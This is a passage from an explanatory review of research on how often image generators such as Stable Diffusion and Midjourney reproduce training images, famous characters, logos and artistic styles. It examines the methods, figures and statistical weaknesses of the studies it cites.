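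Rare copies hardly affect MMD², as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. If one output in a hundred repeated a randomly chosen human picture, MMD² would fall by only about 2%. They therefore added a nearest-neighbour audit, which finds the human picture closest to each machine-made one. An output counts as suspicious only if it is closer to a human picture than 99% of human pictures in the same style are to their own nearest neighbour. About 25 of the 2,500 pictures from each model would count as suspicious by chance.

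The audit flagged none of the Stable Diffusion pictures. For Latent Diffusion, LPIPS flagged six, SSIM (a measure of matching light, contrast and structure) flagged one, and CLIP flagged none. All seven were false alarms. Five of the six LPIPS matches were with the same painting by Correggio, which shared their warm colours and soft textures but not their subjects. The SSIM match scored 0.657, above the threshold of 0.643.

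A human baseline is sensible because it allows for how much artists in one style resemble each other anyway. But the audit covered only 2,500 of the 60,000 human works in the collection. If a model had copied one of the 60,000 at random, the chance that the audit included that work would have been only one in 24. Most of the models' training images also weren't in the collection.

### Automated infringement scores

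Even a perfect measure of resemblance wouldn't show infringement, because it wouldn't separate protected expression from unprotected ideas. Suppose a generated chair gets a CLIP score of 0.8 against a photograph of Arne Jacobsen's Ant chair. The score doesn't show whether the chairs share the particular outline of the Ant's backrest, which may be protected, or just the idea of a three-legged plywood chair.

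Some researchers have tried to automate this judgement. *RLCP* (2024) combines CLIP and LPIPS to imitate the two parts of a US similarity test, but neither score filters out unprotected elements. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attempts this filtering by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the elements of both pictures and remove whatever it classifies as generic or functional. Three copies of GPT-4o then debate how similar the remaining elements are, for up to five rounds, and another copy gives the final score.

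Liu and colleagues ran their main test on the 4,000 test pairs from D-Rep, a larger collection of picture pairs that people had scored from 0 to 5 for similarity. They counted a score of 4 or more as infringement. But people had scored how alike the pictures were, not whether they shared protected expression. They might give two photographs of plain white mugs a 5, and a system that correctly filtered out everything generic about the mugs would then score worse on the test.

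*AMCR* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same pairs but counted only scores above 4 as infringement, so a pair that scored exactly 4 counts as infringement in one paper but not the other. Its system finds the regions of a picture that respond most strongly to the words of the prompt and compares them with the protected work, so that averaging over the whole picture doesn't hide a small logo. It classified 73.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 43.1% for SSCD, 29.8% for LPIPS and 28.6% for pixel distance.

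The improvement is less impressive than it looks. If about 29% of the pairs were infringing, a program that called every pair infringing would get almost exactly the same results as pixel distance, and a program that never found infringement would be right about 71% of the time. There is also an error in Yin and colleagues' results for a second set of pictures. They report an accuracy of 0.307 for pixel distance and an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.573, but F1 can't be higher than 0.47 with that accuracy.

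*From Imitation to Innovation* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ArtBulb, a tool built at Tencent and Peking University and tested with better graders. Artists and copyright experts chose and labelled the test pictures, and ArtBulb agreed with them 86% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o alone. But the researchers kept only pictures that the experts felt confident about, so this figure is weak evidence of how ArtBulb handles borderline cases. ArtBulb also checks whether a set of AI pictures has a consistent style of its own, different from any human artist's. Copyright mostly doesn't protect style, and a picture could pass as distinctive and still contain a copyrighted character such as Mario.

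ArtBulb's threshold, the minimum distance from human art that it requires, is also a choice. When Jia and colleagues raised it from 0.20 to 0.30, the share of approvals that were correct rose from 75% to 90%, but the share of deserving works that were approved fell from 89% to 75%. An artist worried about imitators would probably prefer the higher threshold, while someone selling AI pictures would probably prefer the lower one.

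Jia and colleagues also ran ArtBulb on 19 infringing images from real legal cases. Five legal professionals gave it an average of 4.5 out of 5 for its interface, clear language, detailed analysis and useful recommendations. The ratings did not cover whether its verdicts matched those of the courts. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar system for text under EU law and found it more reliable when similarity was very high or very low than in borderline cases.

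## How often models reproduce training images

Most published figures on copying come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in August 2022. Anyone can download the model and look up the pictures in its training set, so researchers can check its outputs against the originals. Their figures range from about one output in 50 to one in 160,000, mainly because they chose different prompts and counted different things as copies.

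### A random sample of captions

In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues picked 9,000 images at random from a set of 12 million that Stable Diffusion's developers had used in the last rounds of training. They prompted the model with the images' captions, then searched the 12 million for the closest match to each output. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a match with a similarity score above 0.5.

The researchers looked for any object or background that reappeared almost unchanged, so many of the 170 images are partial copies. In one, a room and its furniture reappeared with a different painting on the wall. Some of the images may only resemble their matches, since a score above 0.5 doesn't prove copying.

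With 9,000 outputs, chance alone could move the 1.88% figure to anywhere between about 1.6% and 2.2%. The limits of the search matter more, because it covered only 12 million pictures, less than 0.6% of the training data. A copy of any other picture went unnoticed unless the 12 million included a duplicate of it. For example, the model could reproduce Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training set but not in the part that the researchers searched. The true rate was therefore probably higher, but we can't estimate it by dividing 1.88% by 0.6%, because that would mean over 300% of outputs were copies.

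Using training captions as prompts may have raised the figure, because they sometimes contain phrases that the model associates with one particular picture, and most people's prompts may not. But experienced users often add phrases that are common in the training captions, such as "35mm" or an artist's name. Each copy among the 9,000 outputs matched a picture other than the one its prompt came from.

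### A search for near-copies

Nasr and colleagues looked for the worst cases. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images for each, or 175 million in total. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they treated the caption as a possible case of memorisation and compared the outputs with the training set.

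The paper reports 94 training images recovered under a strict pixel measure and 13 more found by inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye. It gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About a third came with an explicit notice restricting their use.

The same result gives very different rates depending on what it is divided by:

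| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training images recovered per caption tried | 109 ÷ 350,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Copies per image generated, at the minimum of 10 per case | 1,090 ÷ 175 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| Copies per image generated, if all 500 were copies in each case | 54,500 ÷ 175 million | 1 in 3,200 |
| Training images recovered per image in the training set | 109 ÷ 160 million | 1 in 1.5 million |

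None of these figures is the rate for ordinary use. The researchers used the exact captions of heavily duplicated pictures, and someone who describes a chair in their own words is much less likely to use one of those. The figures aren't upper limits either, because the search wasn't designed to find occasional copies. A caption that produced nine copies in 500 attempts wouldn't have counted, so all the other captions could in principle have had a copying rate of 1.8%, though there is no reason to think this happened.

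The risk is also uneven across prompts, which the average doesn't show. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, collected 458 prompts that reliably made Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a particular training image. For most of these prompts, they required the model to reproduce the image from each of ten different samples of starting noise. A user will almost certainly get a copy from one of these prompts but will probably never see one from an ordinary prompt.

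Nasr and colleagues found a higher rate of copying in Imagen, Google's larger model. They tried only the 1,000 most duplicated captions and recovered 23 images, or 2.3%. That rate isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's 109 in 350,000, because the Stable Diffusion search included many captions of less duplicated pictures.

They also trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs. Among about a million outputs, they found copies of 1,280 different training images. These make up 2.5% of the collection, but finding each one took 820 outputs on average.

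### Copies with one part changed

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a way to search for memorised images that takes much less computation. With most prompts, a diffusion model produces only a blur after one denoising step, but with a memorised prompt it can produce a nearly finished picture. Webster used this difference to score the captions of two million duplicated pictures with a single step each, then examined the captions that seemed most likely to be memorised.

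Many of the results were what Webster calls template copies, in which most of a training image reappears but one area varies. Shaw Floors, for instance, had advertised its carpets with pictures of the same room, changing only the carpet. Stable Diffusion reproduced the room with carpets of various colours.

Webster then tested other models:

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Near-copies | Template copies |
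|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 108 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 7 | 8 |

(Webster also writes that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, which conflicts with the four in these results.)

The Midjourney figures come from about 100 prompts that Webster entered by hand, so around 15% of the prompts led to a copy. But these prompts had already produced copies on Stable Diffusion, and Webster varied the number of denoising steps until a copy appeared. The result shows that a commercial generator could reproduce training images, but it is weak evidence of how often customers received them.

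Removing duplicates seems to work much less well against template copies. Advertisements that show different carpets in the same room aren't duplicates as whole pictures, so ordinary duplicate detection can leave them all in the training set, and the model still trains on that room many times.

Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, examined such partial copies by comparing the foreground and background of each picture separately. They generated 20 images for each of 500 prompts from Webster's work, and the outputs for a single prompt matched as many as 17 different training images. A check that compares an output only with the training image belonging to its caption would miss most of these matches.

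Template copies are some of the best evidence for re-synthesis in the strong sense, because anyone can trace the room to a particular set of photographs. They are weaker evidence that models assemble new designs from several sources, such as the back of one chair and the legs of another. The advertiser had already made many versions of one picture with different carpets, and the model learned to do the same.

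### Why models copy some pictures and not others

Duplication in the training set is the best-established cause of reproduction. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in the training set, although their search was biased towards such images. Somepalli and colleagues found that training images with a similarity score above 0.5 to a Stable Diffusion output had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image.

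Repetition in a training set matters when some pictures appear more often than others. Somepalli and colleagues point out that repeating every picture 1,000 times would make no difference if the number of training steps stayed the same. Each picture would still take up the same share of training. But a photograph that appears 1,000 times among pictures that appear once gets 1,000 times as much training as each of them.

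But duplication is neither necessary nor sufficient for copying. Most of the 350,000 heavily duplicated pictures in the Nasr search were never reproduced. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training set, each of which appeared only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 unusual pictures in the same test. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, removing 5,275 near-duplicates reduced the number of copied images only from 1,280 to 986.

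Some pictures also seem easier to memorise than others. Nasr and colleagues compared the 1,280 images with 361 that a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, had copied from the same collection. The two lists shared 244 images, whereas they would have shared about ten by chance.

#### Captions

A model can learn to link a distinctive caption to one picture. Webster found that, among duplicated training pictures, those that models nearly copied were more likely to have appeared repeatedly with the same caption. If a hundred copies of a photograph all have the caption "Ann Graham Lotz", the model is likely to link those words to that photograph more strongly than if each copy had a different caption.

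A few words in a prompt can be enough to make a model copy part of a training image. When Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a description of a picture, Stable Diffusion produced the same sofa about 20% of the time. The sellers of these prints had presumably shown many different pictures above that sofa, and their captions described the print but not the furniture. A user who asks only for a print could therefore get a copied sofa.

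Kim and No found another cause of copying in the way Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes prompts. Its text encoder, CLIP, converts each prompt into 77 lists of numbers, one for each word or part of a word. Most prompts are shorter than that, so the program fills the empty places by repeating the marker for the end of the text. CLIP's training makes this marker's numbers a summary of the whole prompt, so a short prompt gives the image model the same summary dozens of times.

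To test whether this mattered, Kim and No blanked out different parts of the converted prompts and compared the new outputs with the original copies:

| Part that they blanked out | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| The words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| The end marker, but not its repetitions | 0.95 |
| The repetitions | 0.07 |

Removing the words left much of the picture intact, but removing the repetitions produced a different picture. Filling the empty places with exclamation marks instead also reduced the similarity to 0.14.

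Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different version of CLIP that doesn't repeat the end marker, and it produces almost no near-copies. Kim and No argue that this change explains the improvement more than the removal of duplicates does. Their experiment is good evidence that the repetitions help version 1.4 reproduce memorised pictures. It doesn't show why version 2.1 copies less, because its developers changed both the training data and CLIP. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train one model with only the data changed and another with only CLIP changed.

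The repeated marker can't explain copying in general either. The CIFAR-10 models had no captions and still copied training images, and Stable Diffusion 2 kept producing template copies.

#### Size and length of training

Copying begins sooner with fewer training images, as Bonnaire and colleagues found. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small models for 100,000 steps on different numbers of CIFAR-10 pictures and generated 500 images with each:

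| Training images | Copies among 500 outputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

A model trained on 1,000 images for three times as long produced 24 copies instead of two.

Finding no copies in a sample doesn't show that a model never copies. If a model copies once in 820 outputs, roughly the rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Nasr and colleagues, there is about a 54% chance of seeing no copies among 500. Majhi and Bagchi complain that reported memorisation rates usually come without error bars. They tested 61 Stable Diffusion images from a standard list of memorised pictures and confirmed 36 when they limited the expected share of false alarms to 5%. With a measure designed to catch occasional copying, they confirmed 46.

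Larger models may copy more because they have more room to store details. Imagen had two billion weights and Stable Diffusion had 890 million. But Imagen also trained for longer on a smaller set of pictures, so size may not be the main reason it copied more. Nasr and colleagues found that generators with better image quality tended to copy more, and warned that the problem might grow as models improved. The later results for Stable Diffusion 2 suggest that developers can avoid this, at least for near-copies.

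### Memorised pictures that ordinary use rarely shows

Prompting a model with captions can uncover only the training images it reproduces in response to those captions. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a prompt. They added noise to an image, had the model remove the noise, and repeated the process on each result up to 10,000 times.

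If there is too little noise, the picture fades into a plain colour or a simple pattern. With more noise, it keeps changing until it reaches an image that the model restores every time. One run turned an unrelated photograph into a room with a yellow chair, which lasted more than 2,000 rounds, and then into a room with a white sofa. Somepalli and colleagues had found the same two rooms among the images that Stable Diffusion copied most often.

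Other runs ended at company logos, a golf bag and several backpacks. Reverse image searches found close matches for them online. One match was the Ogio Convoy 320 backpack, and the 500 prompts that Di and colleagues tested include one for what appears to be the same product. The model had evidently learned particular commercial products in detail, not just what backpacks generally look like.

To check that a stable picture was memorised, Sharma and Martiniani started some runs with a prompt and then removed it. With the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", which is known to reproduce a particular photograph, the picture stayed the same for another 1,000 rounds in four of five runs. With "Abbey Road album cover", the model drew a rough version of the street crossing, which disappeared within a few rounds of removing the prompt. The model seems to have learned the general idea of the cover without storing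 the photograph itself. However, other known copies of training images also disappeared before 1,000 rounds, so a picture that disappears may still be memorised.

Sharma and Martiniani conclude that ordinary sampling may substantially underestimate memorisation. That is plausible for what the model stores, but it doesn't mean that users see more copies than earlier studies found, because people don't normally run a picture through a generator thousands of times. Sharma and Martiniani also haven't measured what share of the memorised pictures their method finds, so the method doesn't yet give a rate.

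### Models fine-tuned on a few pictures

The fine-tuning method partly determines how much a fine-tuned model such as Kalu's will copy its training images. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested two common methods in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*. DreamBooth adjusts most of the model's weights, while LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on.

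The extraction method compares the fine-tuned model with the original at every denoising step and exaggerates the difference, which pushes the output towards the new training images. It generates 50 pictures for each training image, groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. The table shows the share of training images it recovered. A loose match has an SSCD score above 0.6, and a strict match has a score above 0.7.

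| Training images | Fine-tuning method | Ordinary prompting, loose match | Extraction, loose match | Extraction, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pictures by one artist | DreamBooth | 1% | 22% | 6% |
| 10 pictures by one artist | LoRA | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 to 6 photographs of one object | DreamBooth | 11% | 45% | 25% |
| 4 to 6 photographs of one object | LoRA | 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Public models from Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 0% | 38% | 13% |
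| Public models from Hugging Face | LoRA | 0% | 11% | 2% |

The last two rows cover only ten models, so their percentages are rough, but the gap between prompting and extraction is large. Kalu also used DreamBooth, so people who typed prompts into his model probably saw few copies of Mengert's illustrations, but someone who downloaded it might have been able to recover several. Wu and colleagues recovered a smaller share when the training set was larger, so the figure for 32 illustrations may well be below 22%. Wu and colleagues suggest that artists could use extracted images as evidence that someone had trained on their work.

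LoRA add-ons can closely reproduce their training images. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports average similarity scores of 0.74 to 0.93 between outputs and training images for add-ons trained on Pokémon pictures or celebrity faces. Removing duplicates reduced the highest average from 0.93 to 0.53. The paper also cites earlier work in which larger add-ons memorised more.

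Longer training has a similar effect. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and generated 200 images at two points in training. After 8,192 steps, the outputs were about as varied as the training set. After 262,144 steps, their similarity to the nearest training image had doubled, and some were copies.

### Newer and closed models

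Near-copies seem to be much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes this, and its experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.0 therefore cover only template copies. Di and colleagues also gave their 500 prompts to Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, and found no significant memorisation in 2,500 outputs. But those prompts were known to produce memorised images in version 1.4, and Di and colleagues acknowledge that a newer model with different training data may have memorised other pictures.

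Researchers keep returning to Stable Diffusion 1.4 partly because, according to *Finding DoRI* (2025), it was the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that reproduce memorised images. Kim and No write that nobody had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation. *From Modes to Memories* (September 2026) still used version 1.4 and 94 of Webster's examples. These studies explain well how memorisation works in a model from 2022, but they can't show how often designers get copies from the generators they use now.

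Little has been published on near-copying in the closed models of 2025 and 2026. Their developers generally don't release the training sets, so an outsider who suspects that an image is a copy can look for the original on the web but not in the training data. Cyclic denoising needs control over the noise, which the usual online services don't offer, and extraction from fine-tuned models needs the weights.

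Repeating the 175-million-image search would cost $1.75 million even at one cent per image. A smaller test would cost less, but if 1,000 outputs contained no near-copies, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million images. A developer could run a much larger test at lower cost and compare the outputs directly with its own training set, as the Google researchers did with Imagen.

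## Recognisable characters, products and styles

A developer could compare a million outputs with its training set, find no near-copies and still have a model that draws Super Mario whenever a user asks. If an output shows Mario skiing and no training picture does, a search for matching pictures will find nothing.

### How a model learns a design

Suppose the captions of 10,000 training pictures mention Snoopy, the dog from the comic strip *Peanuts*. He sleeps on his doghouse in some and dances in others, and the backgrounds vary. In each training round, the model estimates the noise added to one of these pictures from the caption and whatever is still visible. When the picture is almost all noise, neither it nor the caption shows whether the dog is asleep or dancing. But nearly all the pictures have the same white body, black ears and round nose, so the model makes smaller errors if it predicts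 these features whenever the caption mentions Snoopy. When a user later types "Snoopy", the model reproduces the features that the pictures share, while the pose and scene depend on the starting noise and the rest of the prompt.

Taking any one picture out of the training set would change almost nothing. Removing duplicates wouldn't help much either, because most of the 10,000 pictures aren't duplicates.

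An image model learns what Snoopy looks like in the same way it learns what oak chairs look like, and defenders are right to call this generalisation. But Snoopy, unlike oak chairs in general, is the design of one person, Charles Schulz. A model can therefore learn a general concept and reproduce his design at the same time.

The law professor Matthew Sag gave the first clear account of this in 2023 and called it the "Snoopy problem": the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it. Sag asked Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for Snoopy lying on a red doghouse with Christmas lights. All the results were plainly Snoopy, though none exactly matched a picture Sag could find. When Sag tried to recreate a 1936 painting by Salvador Dalí, the eight results were obvious imitations of Dalí, but none looked much like the painting.

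Models can also closely reproduce individual artworks. When Sag asked Midjourney for a black-and-white stencil of a little girl reaching for a heart-shaped red balloon, without naming Banksy, it produced pictures strikingly similar to the street artist's well-known mural. Many slightly different pictures of that mural exist, so a model can learn it much as it learns a character.

Sag chose the examples and showed only a few images for each, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often models copy. Part of the contrast also comes from the law, which protects a character in any pose, so far more outputs count as copies of Snoopy than of the Dalí painting.

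### Midjourney and DALL-E 3 in January 2024

The best-known demonstration is *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, an artist who has worked on Hollywood films, tested an early version of Midjourney v6 with increasingly vague prompts. Midjourney produced images nearly identical to shots from a film when the prompt named the film, and it still drew Darth Vader and other *Star Wars* characters when the prompt contained no names. The single word "screencap" produced pictures that closely resembled frames from films. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 returned a set of familiar characters for the prompt "animated toys".

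The film frames are near-copies, or close to it, and most of the characters are examples of the Snoopy problem. "Animated toys" is the most worrying of these prompts for an ordinary user, because someone planning a new cartoon might well type it. A user who types "screencap", which means a still, is more or less asking for a picture from an existing film or programme.

Marcus and Southen found hundreds of examples in two weeks but don't report how many prompts failed. They call near-verbatim copying by language models an "existence proof", which shows that something can happen but not how often. The same is true of their images. Marcus wrote on Substack that Avram Piltch of the website Tom's Hardware had already replicated the gist of their results.

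Tests are harder to repeat exactly on a service that its owner can change at any time. One user got pictures of the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO from DALL-E 3, but later got a refusal for the same prompt. Midjourney banned Southen more than once during the tests.

### Prompts that don't name the character

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, measured how often this happens. They chose 50 popular characters from films, animation and video games, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They asked an image model for each character, first by name and then with a description or a few keywords that left the name out. They used GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can analyse pictures, to check whether the character had appeared.

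Most of the results come from Playground v2.5, a model that anyone can download. It drew about 30 of the 50 characters when the prompt named them, and still drew about 24 when the prompt was a 60-word description without the name.

To find the most effective keywords, He and colleagues looked for the words that appeared most often with a character's name in the captions of LAION, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. A prompt of five such words worked almost as well as the 60-word description, and a prompt of 20 worked better. The prompt "videogame, plumber" was enough to produce Mario.

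This result shows why the legal line between idea and expression is hard for a model to follow. Mario is practically the only famous plumber in video games. Web pictures therefore show the idea of a video game plumber almost entirely as Mario, and a model trained on them has little chance to learn what else such a plumber might look like. Sethi and colleagues found something similar with coloured shapes. Their models could reliably draw a shape in a new colour only after training on that shape in several other colours.

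The model also seems to depend heavily on the exact words. Even small misspellings of a character's name generally stopped the character from appearing.

The 48% success rate is for descriptions that GPT-4 wrote to match the characters' appearance, so it doesn't show how often users get famous characters unintentionally. A 60-word description of a red cap, a bushy moustache and blue overalls is nearly an explicit request for Mario. The short keyword prompts are better evidence of unintentional reproduction, but He and colleagues selected the keywords because they were likely to produce the characters. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require checking a random sample of real users' prompts.

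### Tests on newer models

Hoag, Modas and colleagues ran a larger test at Sony AI in March 2026, described in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana, using 1,809 prompts for 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. They generated two images for each prompt that the service accepted.

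| | He and colleagues | Hoag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they looked for | 50 popular characters | 201 characters, celebrities and logos |
| Source of these figures | One model, Playground v2.5 | Average of 14 models |
| Success rate with the name in the prompt | About 60% | About 50% |
| Success rate without the name | About 48% | 27–28% |
| Accuracy of the automatic checker | 82.5% | 67.7% |

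The lower figures for 2026 aren't evidence that models have improved. The Sony test included less famous characters, and a different program wrote the descriptions. Some services also refused prompts, and Hoag and colleagues counted each refusal as a case where nothing recognisable appeared. Services refused 7–8% of the prompts without names, so something recognisable appeared in about 30% of the images they did generate.

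The checker is a bigger problem. It was an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL, which looked for any recognisable character, celebrity or logo. Its published scores imply that it reported one in nearly half of the test pictures that people had labelled as not showing the intended subject. Some of those reports may have been correct, because the pictures may have shown a different character or logo. The false alarm rate must also have been lower on the models' own images, since the checker flagged only about 30% of those made from prompts without names. But many of those flags could still be false alarms.

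Many of the descriptions also hinted strongly at their subjects. The keywords for Wonder Woman included "golden lasso", "tiara" and "amazonian armor". One description of Apple's logo mentioned a stylised fruit with a bite taken out of it and a technology company in California.

Individual examples are more convincing than the averages. Hoag and colleagues show 56 attempts to generate Wonder Woman, covering all 14 models and four kinds of prompt, two of which left out her name. The services refused 15 attempts, and the checker recognised a character in 40 of the other 41. The actor Daniel Craig was recognisable in only 19 of 49, perhaps because a description such as "short, dark hair, piercing blue eyes" fits thousands of people.

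More famous subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less famous ones. This is consistent with models learning a design from many pictures of it, but Hoag and colleagues point out that their checker may also be better at recognising famous subjects. Sony has an interest in the results because it owns some of the characters tested, such as Aloy from the *Horizon* games.

The Sony test left out a newer version of Nano Banana that was already available. Haviv and colleagues used this version, which they call Nano Banana 3 Pro, to make recognisable pictures of Mario, but they didn't measure how often it produces them. As far as they know, none of the pictures they made are in the training data.

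### Products, buildings and clothes

The logo results are probably the most worrying for product designers. On average, logos appeared more often than any other category in the Sony test. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* describes a user who got an image resembling a can of Coca-Cola from Midjourney with a prompt that only hinted at it.

A model can learn the outline of a famous product, such as the Ant chair, from many different photographs, just as it learns a character such as Snoopy.

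Kedar Benjamin kept getting swooshes on generated shoes, possibly for a slightly different reason. He told Bartlett and Camba that even when there was no swoosh, the model sometimes added shapes that resembled one. So many photographs of trainers show Nikes that a model may treat something like a swoosh as a normal part of a shoe. If so, a designer could get another company's trade mark from a prompt unrelated to that company.

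These are anecdotes, however. The study by He and colleagues tested only characters, and the Sony test covered logos but not the shapes of products, so neither measured how often a prompt for a dining chair, a museum or a winter coat produces a recognisable existing design. Design researchers have often studied other questions. Bartlett and Camba cite a fashion study in which people thought human designers had created most of the generated clothes, and an architectural study in which the model often drew buildings that nobody could construct. Neither finding shows whether the designs already existed. *When Discourse Stalls* describes an architecture firm whose generated facades and staircases looked like Zaha Hadid's work, but a resemblance to her style doesn't show that they matched any particular building.

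Researchers could easily adapt the method of He and colleagues to furniture. They could describe 50 well-known chairs without naming the chairs or their designers, generate several images from each description and ask furniture historians which chairs they recognised. They could also use generic prompts such as "a dining chair" to see how often the same chairs appear by accident.

Obscure designs would be much harder to test. A historian or an automatic checker will recognise the Ant but probably not a small manufacturer's shoe sole, so someone would have to search catalogues and design registers.

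Designers face the same difficulty with every image they use. Participants in Muehlhaus and Steimle's study raised this worry, and the two researchers want future tools to show designers how closely an output resembles designs in the training set, or to let them explore the training set themselves. Such tools would help with the Ant, but not with a chair that the same model has already generated for somebody else. Bartlett and Camba quote OpenAI's warning that output "may not be unique across users".

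### Design fixation

Even if a generator's pictures are all new, designers who look at them may produce less original work because of design fixation, the tendency to keep returning to the features of an example they have seen. In 1991, Jansson and Smith found that designers who saw an example solution produced about as many designs as those who didn't, but their designs resembled the example more.

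*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI images help people think of designs unlike an example they have been shown. Sixty participants had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar, the character that represents it on screen. All of them saw the same example avatar, which had 14 distinctive features. One group worked without help, one could use Google's image search and one could use Midjourney v4.

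The researchers counted each participant's sketches, the number of different types among them and how rarely other participants had the same type of idea. They also gave each sketch a fixation score:

fixation score = features repeated from the example ÷ 14

A sketch that repeated seven of the features would score 0.5.

The Midjourney group had higher fixation scores than the other two groups. They also produced fewer ideas than the group without help, and their ideas were less varied and less original. The fixation score measures only what people took from the example avatar, so these results don't show that Midjourney copied anything from its training set. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that fixation arises partly when people write their prompts, which makes sense if they describe what they have just seen and get similar pictures back. Some participants stopped copying the example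 and copied Midjourney's pictures instead.

Writing prompts and waiting for pictures take time, which may explain why the Midjourney group produced fewer sketches. This doesn't as easily explain why each sketch repeated more of the example. The study dates from May 2023, and a faster or more varied generator might have a different effect.

Experiments on generative AI and design fixation have had contradictory results, according to *Inkspire* (2025). Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an AI sketching partner helped people overcome fixation. The tool in *Inkspire* shows designers rougher versions of AI images because polished ones may make them settle on a design too early.

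People learn from good work, so hiding examples altogether can make their designs worse. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) note in *Innovating with Generative AI* that people in design contests produce better but less original work when they can see the leading entries. They suggest showing designers AI-made variants of the best entries that keep core elements, such as motifs and composition, but change the surface appearance. Designers could then learn what makes an entry work without copying how it looks. This might reduce fixation, but copyright can protect motifs and composition, so a design that looks more original could still be legally too close to the contest entry.

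De Freitas and colleagues also warn that an industry can lose variety even when each person becomes more productive. Their evidence comes mainly from language models, which tend to give different users similar ideas. If image models do the same, a hundred designers who each ask for a new chair may get similar designs, even if none of the designs resembles a chair in the training set.

### Style

*When Discourse Stalls* says that generated images more commonly resemble existing work in style than reproduce it almost pixel for pixel. This is very likely true, but the essay includes no measurement, and style is harder to measure than characters because people mostly agree on whether a picture shows Mario but agree much less about style. For example, Boing Boing thought the Mengert model's output looked a lot like Hollie Mengert's work, but Mengert didn't.

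In a later paper, *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli and other researchers tried to measure similarity in style by training a network to compare the style of pictures instead of their subjects. According to Hoag and colleagues, their benchmark covers 3,840 tags for artistic styles. Such tags can't fully separate style from subject. Monet often painted water lilies, so a network that learns what pictures tagged with his name have in common may learn to detect lilies as well as brushwork.

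An imitation of a style can also be recognisable without being accurate. Mukherjee and Chang found that newer models' imitations of Monet's water lilies were, as a group, further from the real paintings than an older model's, although viewers might still call them Monets. For an artist who loses commissions to imitations, customers' acceptance of them probably matters more than their accuracy. A useful study would ask customers to choose between an artist's own pictures and generated ones, and check how often a living artist's style appears when the prompt doesn't name anyone.

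The largest public display of style imitation came in March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within days, users had filled social media with family photographs and internet memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. In a redrawn family photograph, the user supplies the people and their poses, and the model adds the soft colours and simple, rounded faces, without copying a scene or character from a Ghibli film. If Totoro, the large furry creature from *My Neighbour Totoro*, appears behind the family, the picture also contains a Ghibli character.

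OpenAI said at the time that it blocked requests for the style of an individual living artist but allowed broader studio styles. This line is hard to draw for Studio Ghibli, because Hayao Miyazaki, who was still alive, had co-founded the studio and directed many of its best-known films. Under this policy, ChatGPT should refuse a picture "in the style of Hayao Miyazaki" but may draw much the same picture "in the style of Studio Ghibli". The policy would also block requests for Mengert's style by name, which addresses what bothered her most, but users could still ask for the style of a studio that had employed her.

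## When the law treats a generated image as a copy

A court is most likely to treat a generated image as a copy when it shows a famous character. A claim over a single photograph is harder to win, and a claim over the look that many photographs share is harder still. Whether a generated image of a chair or a dress counts as a copy depends heavily on the country.

### Characters

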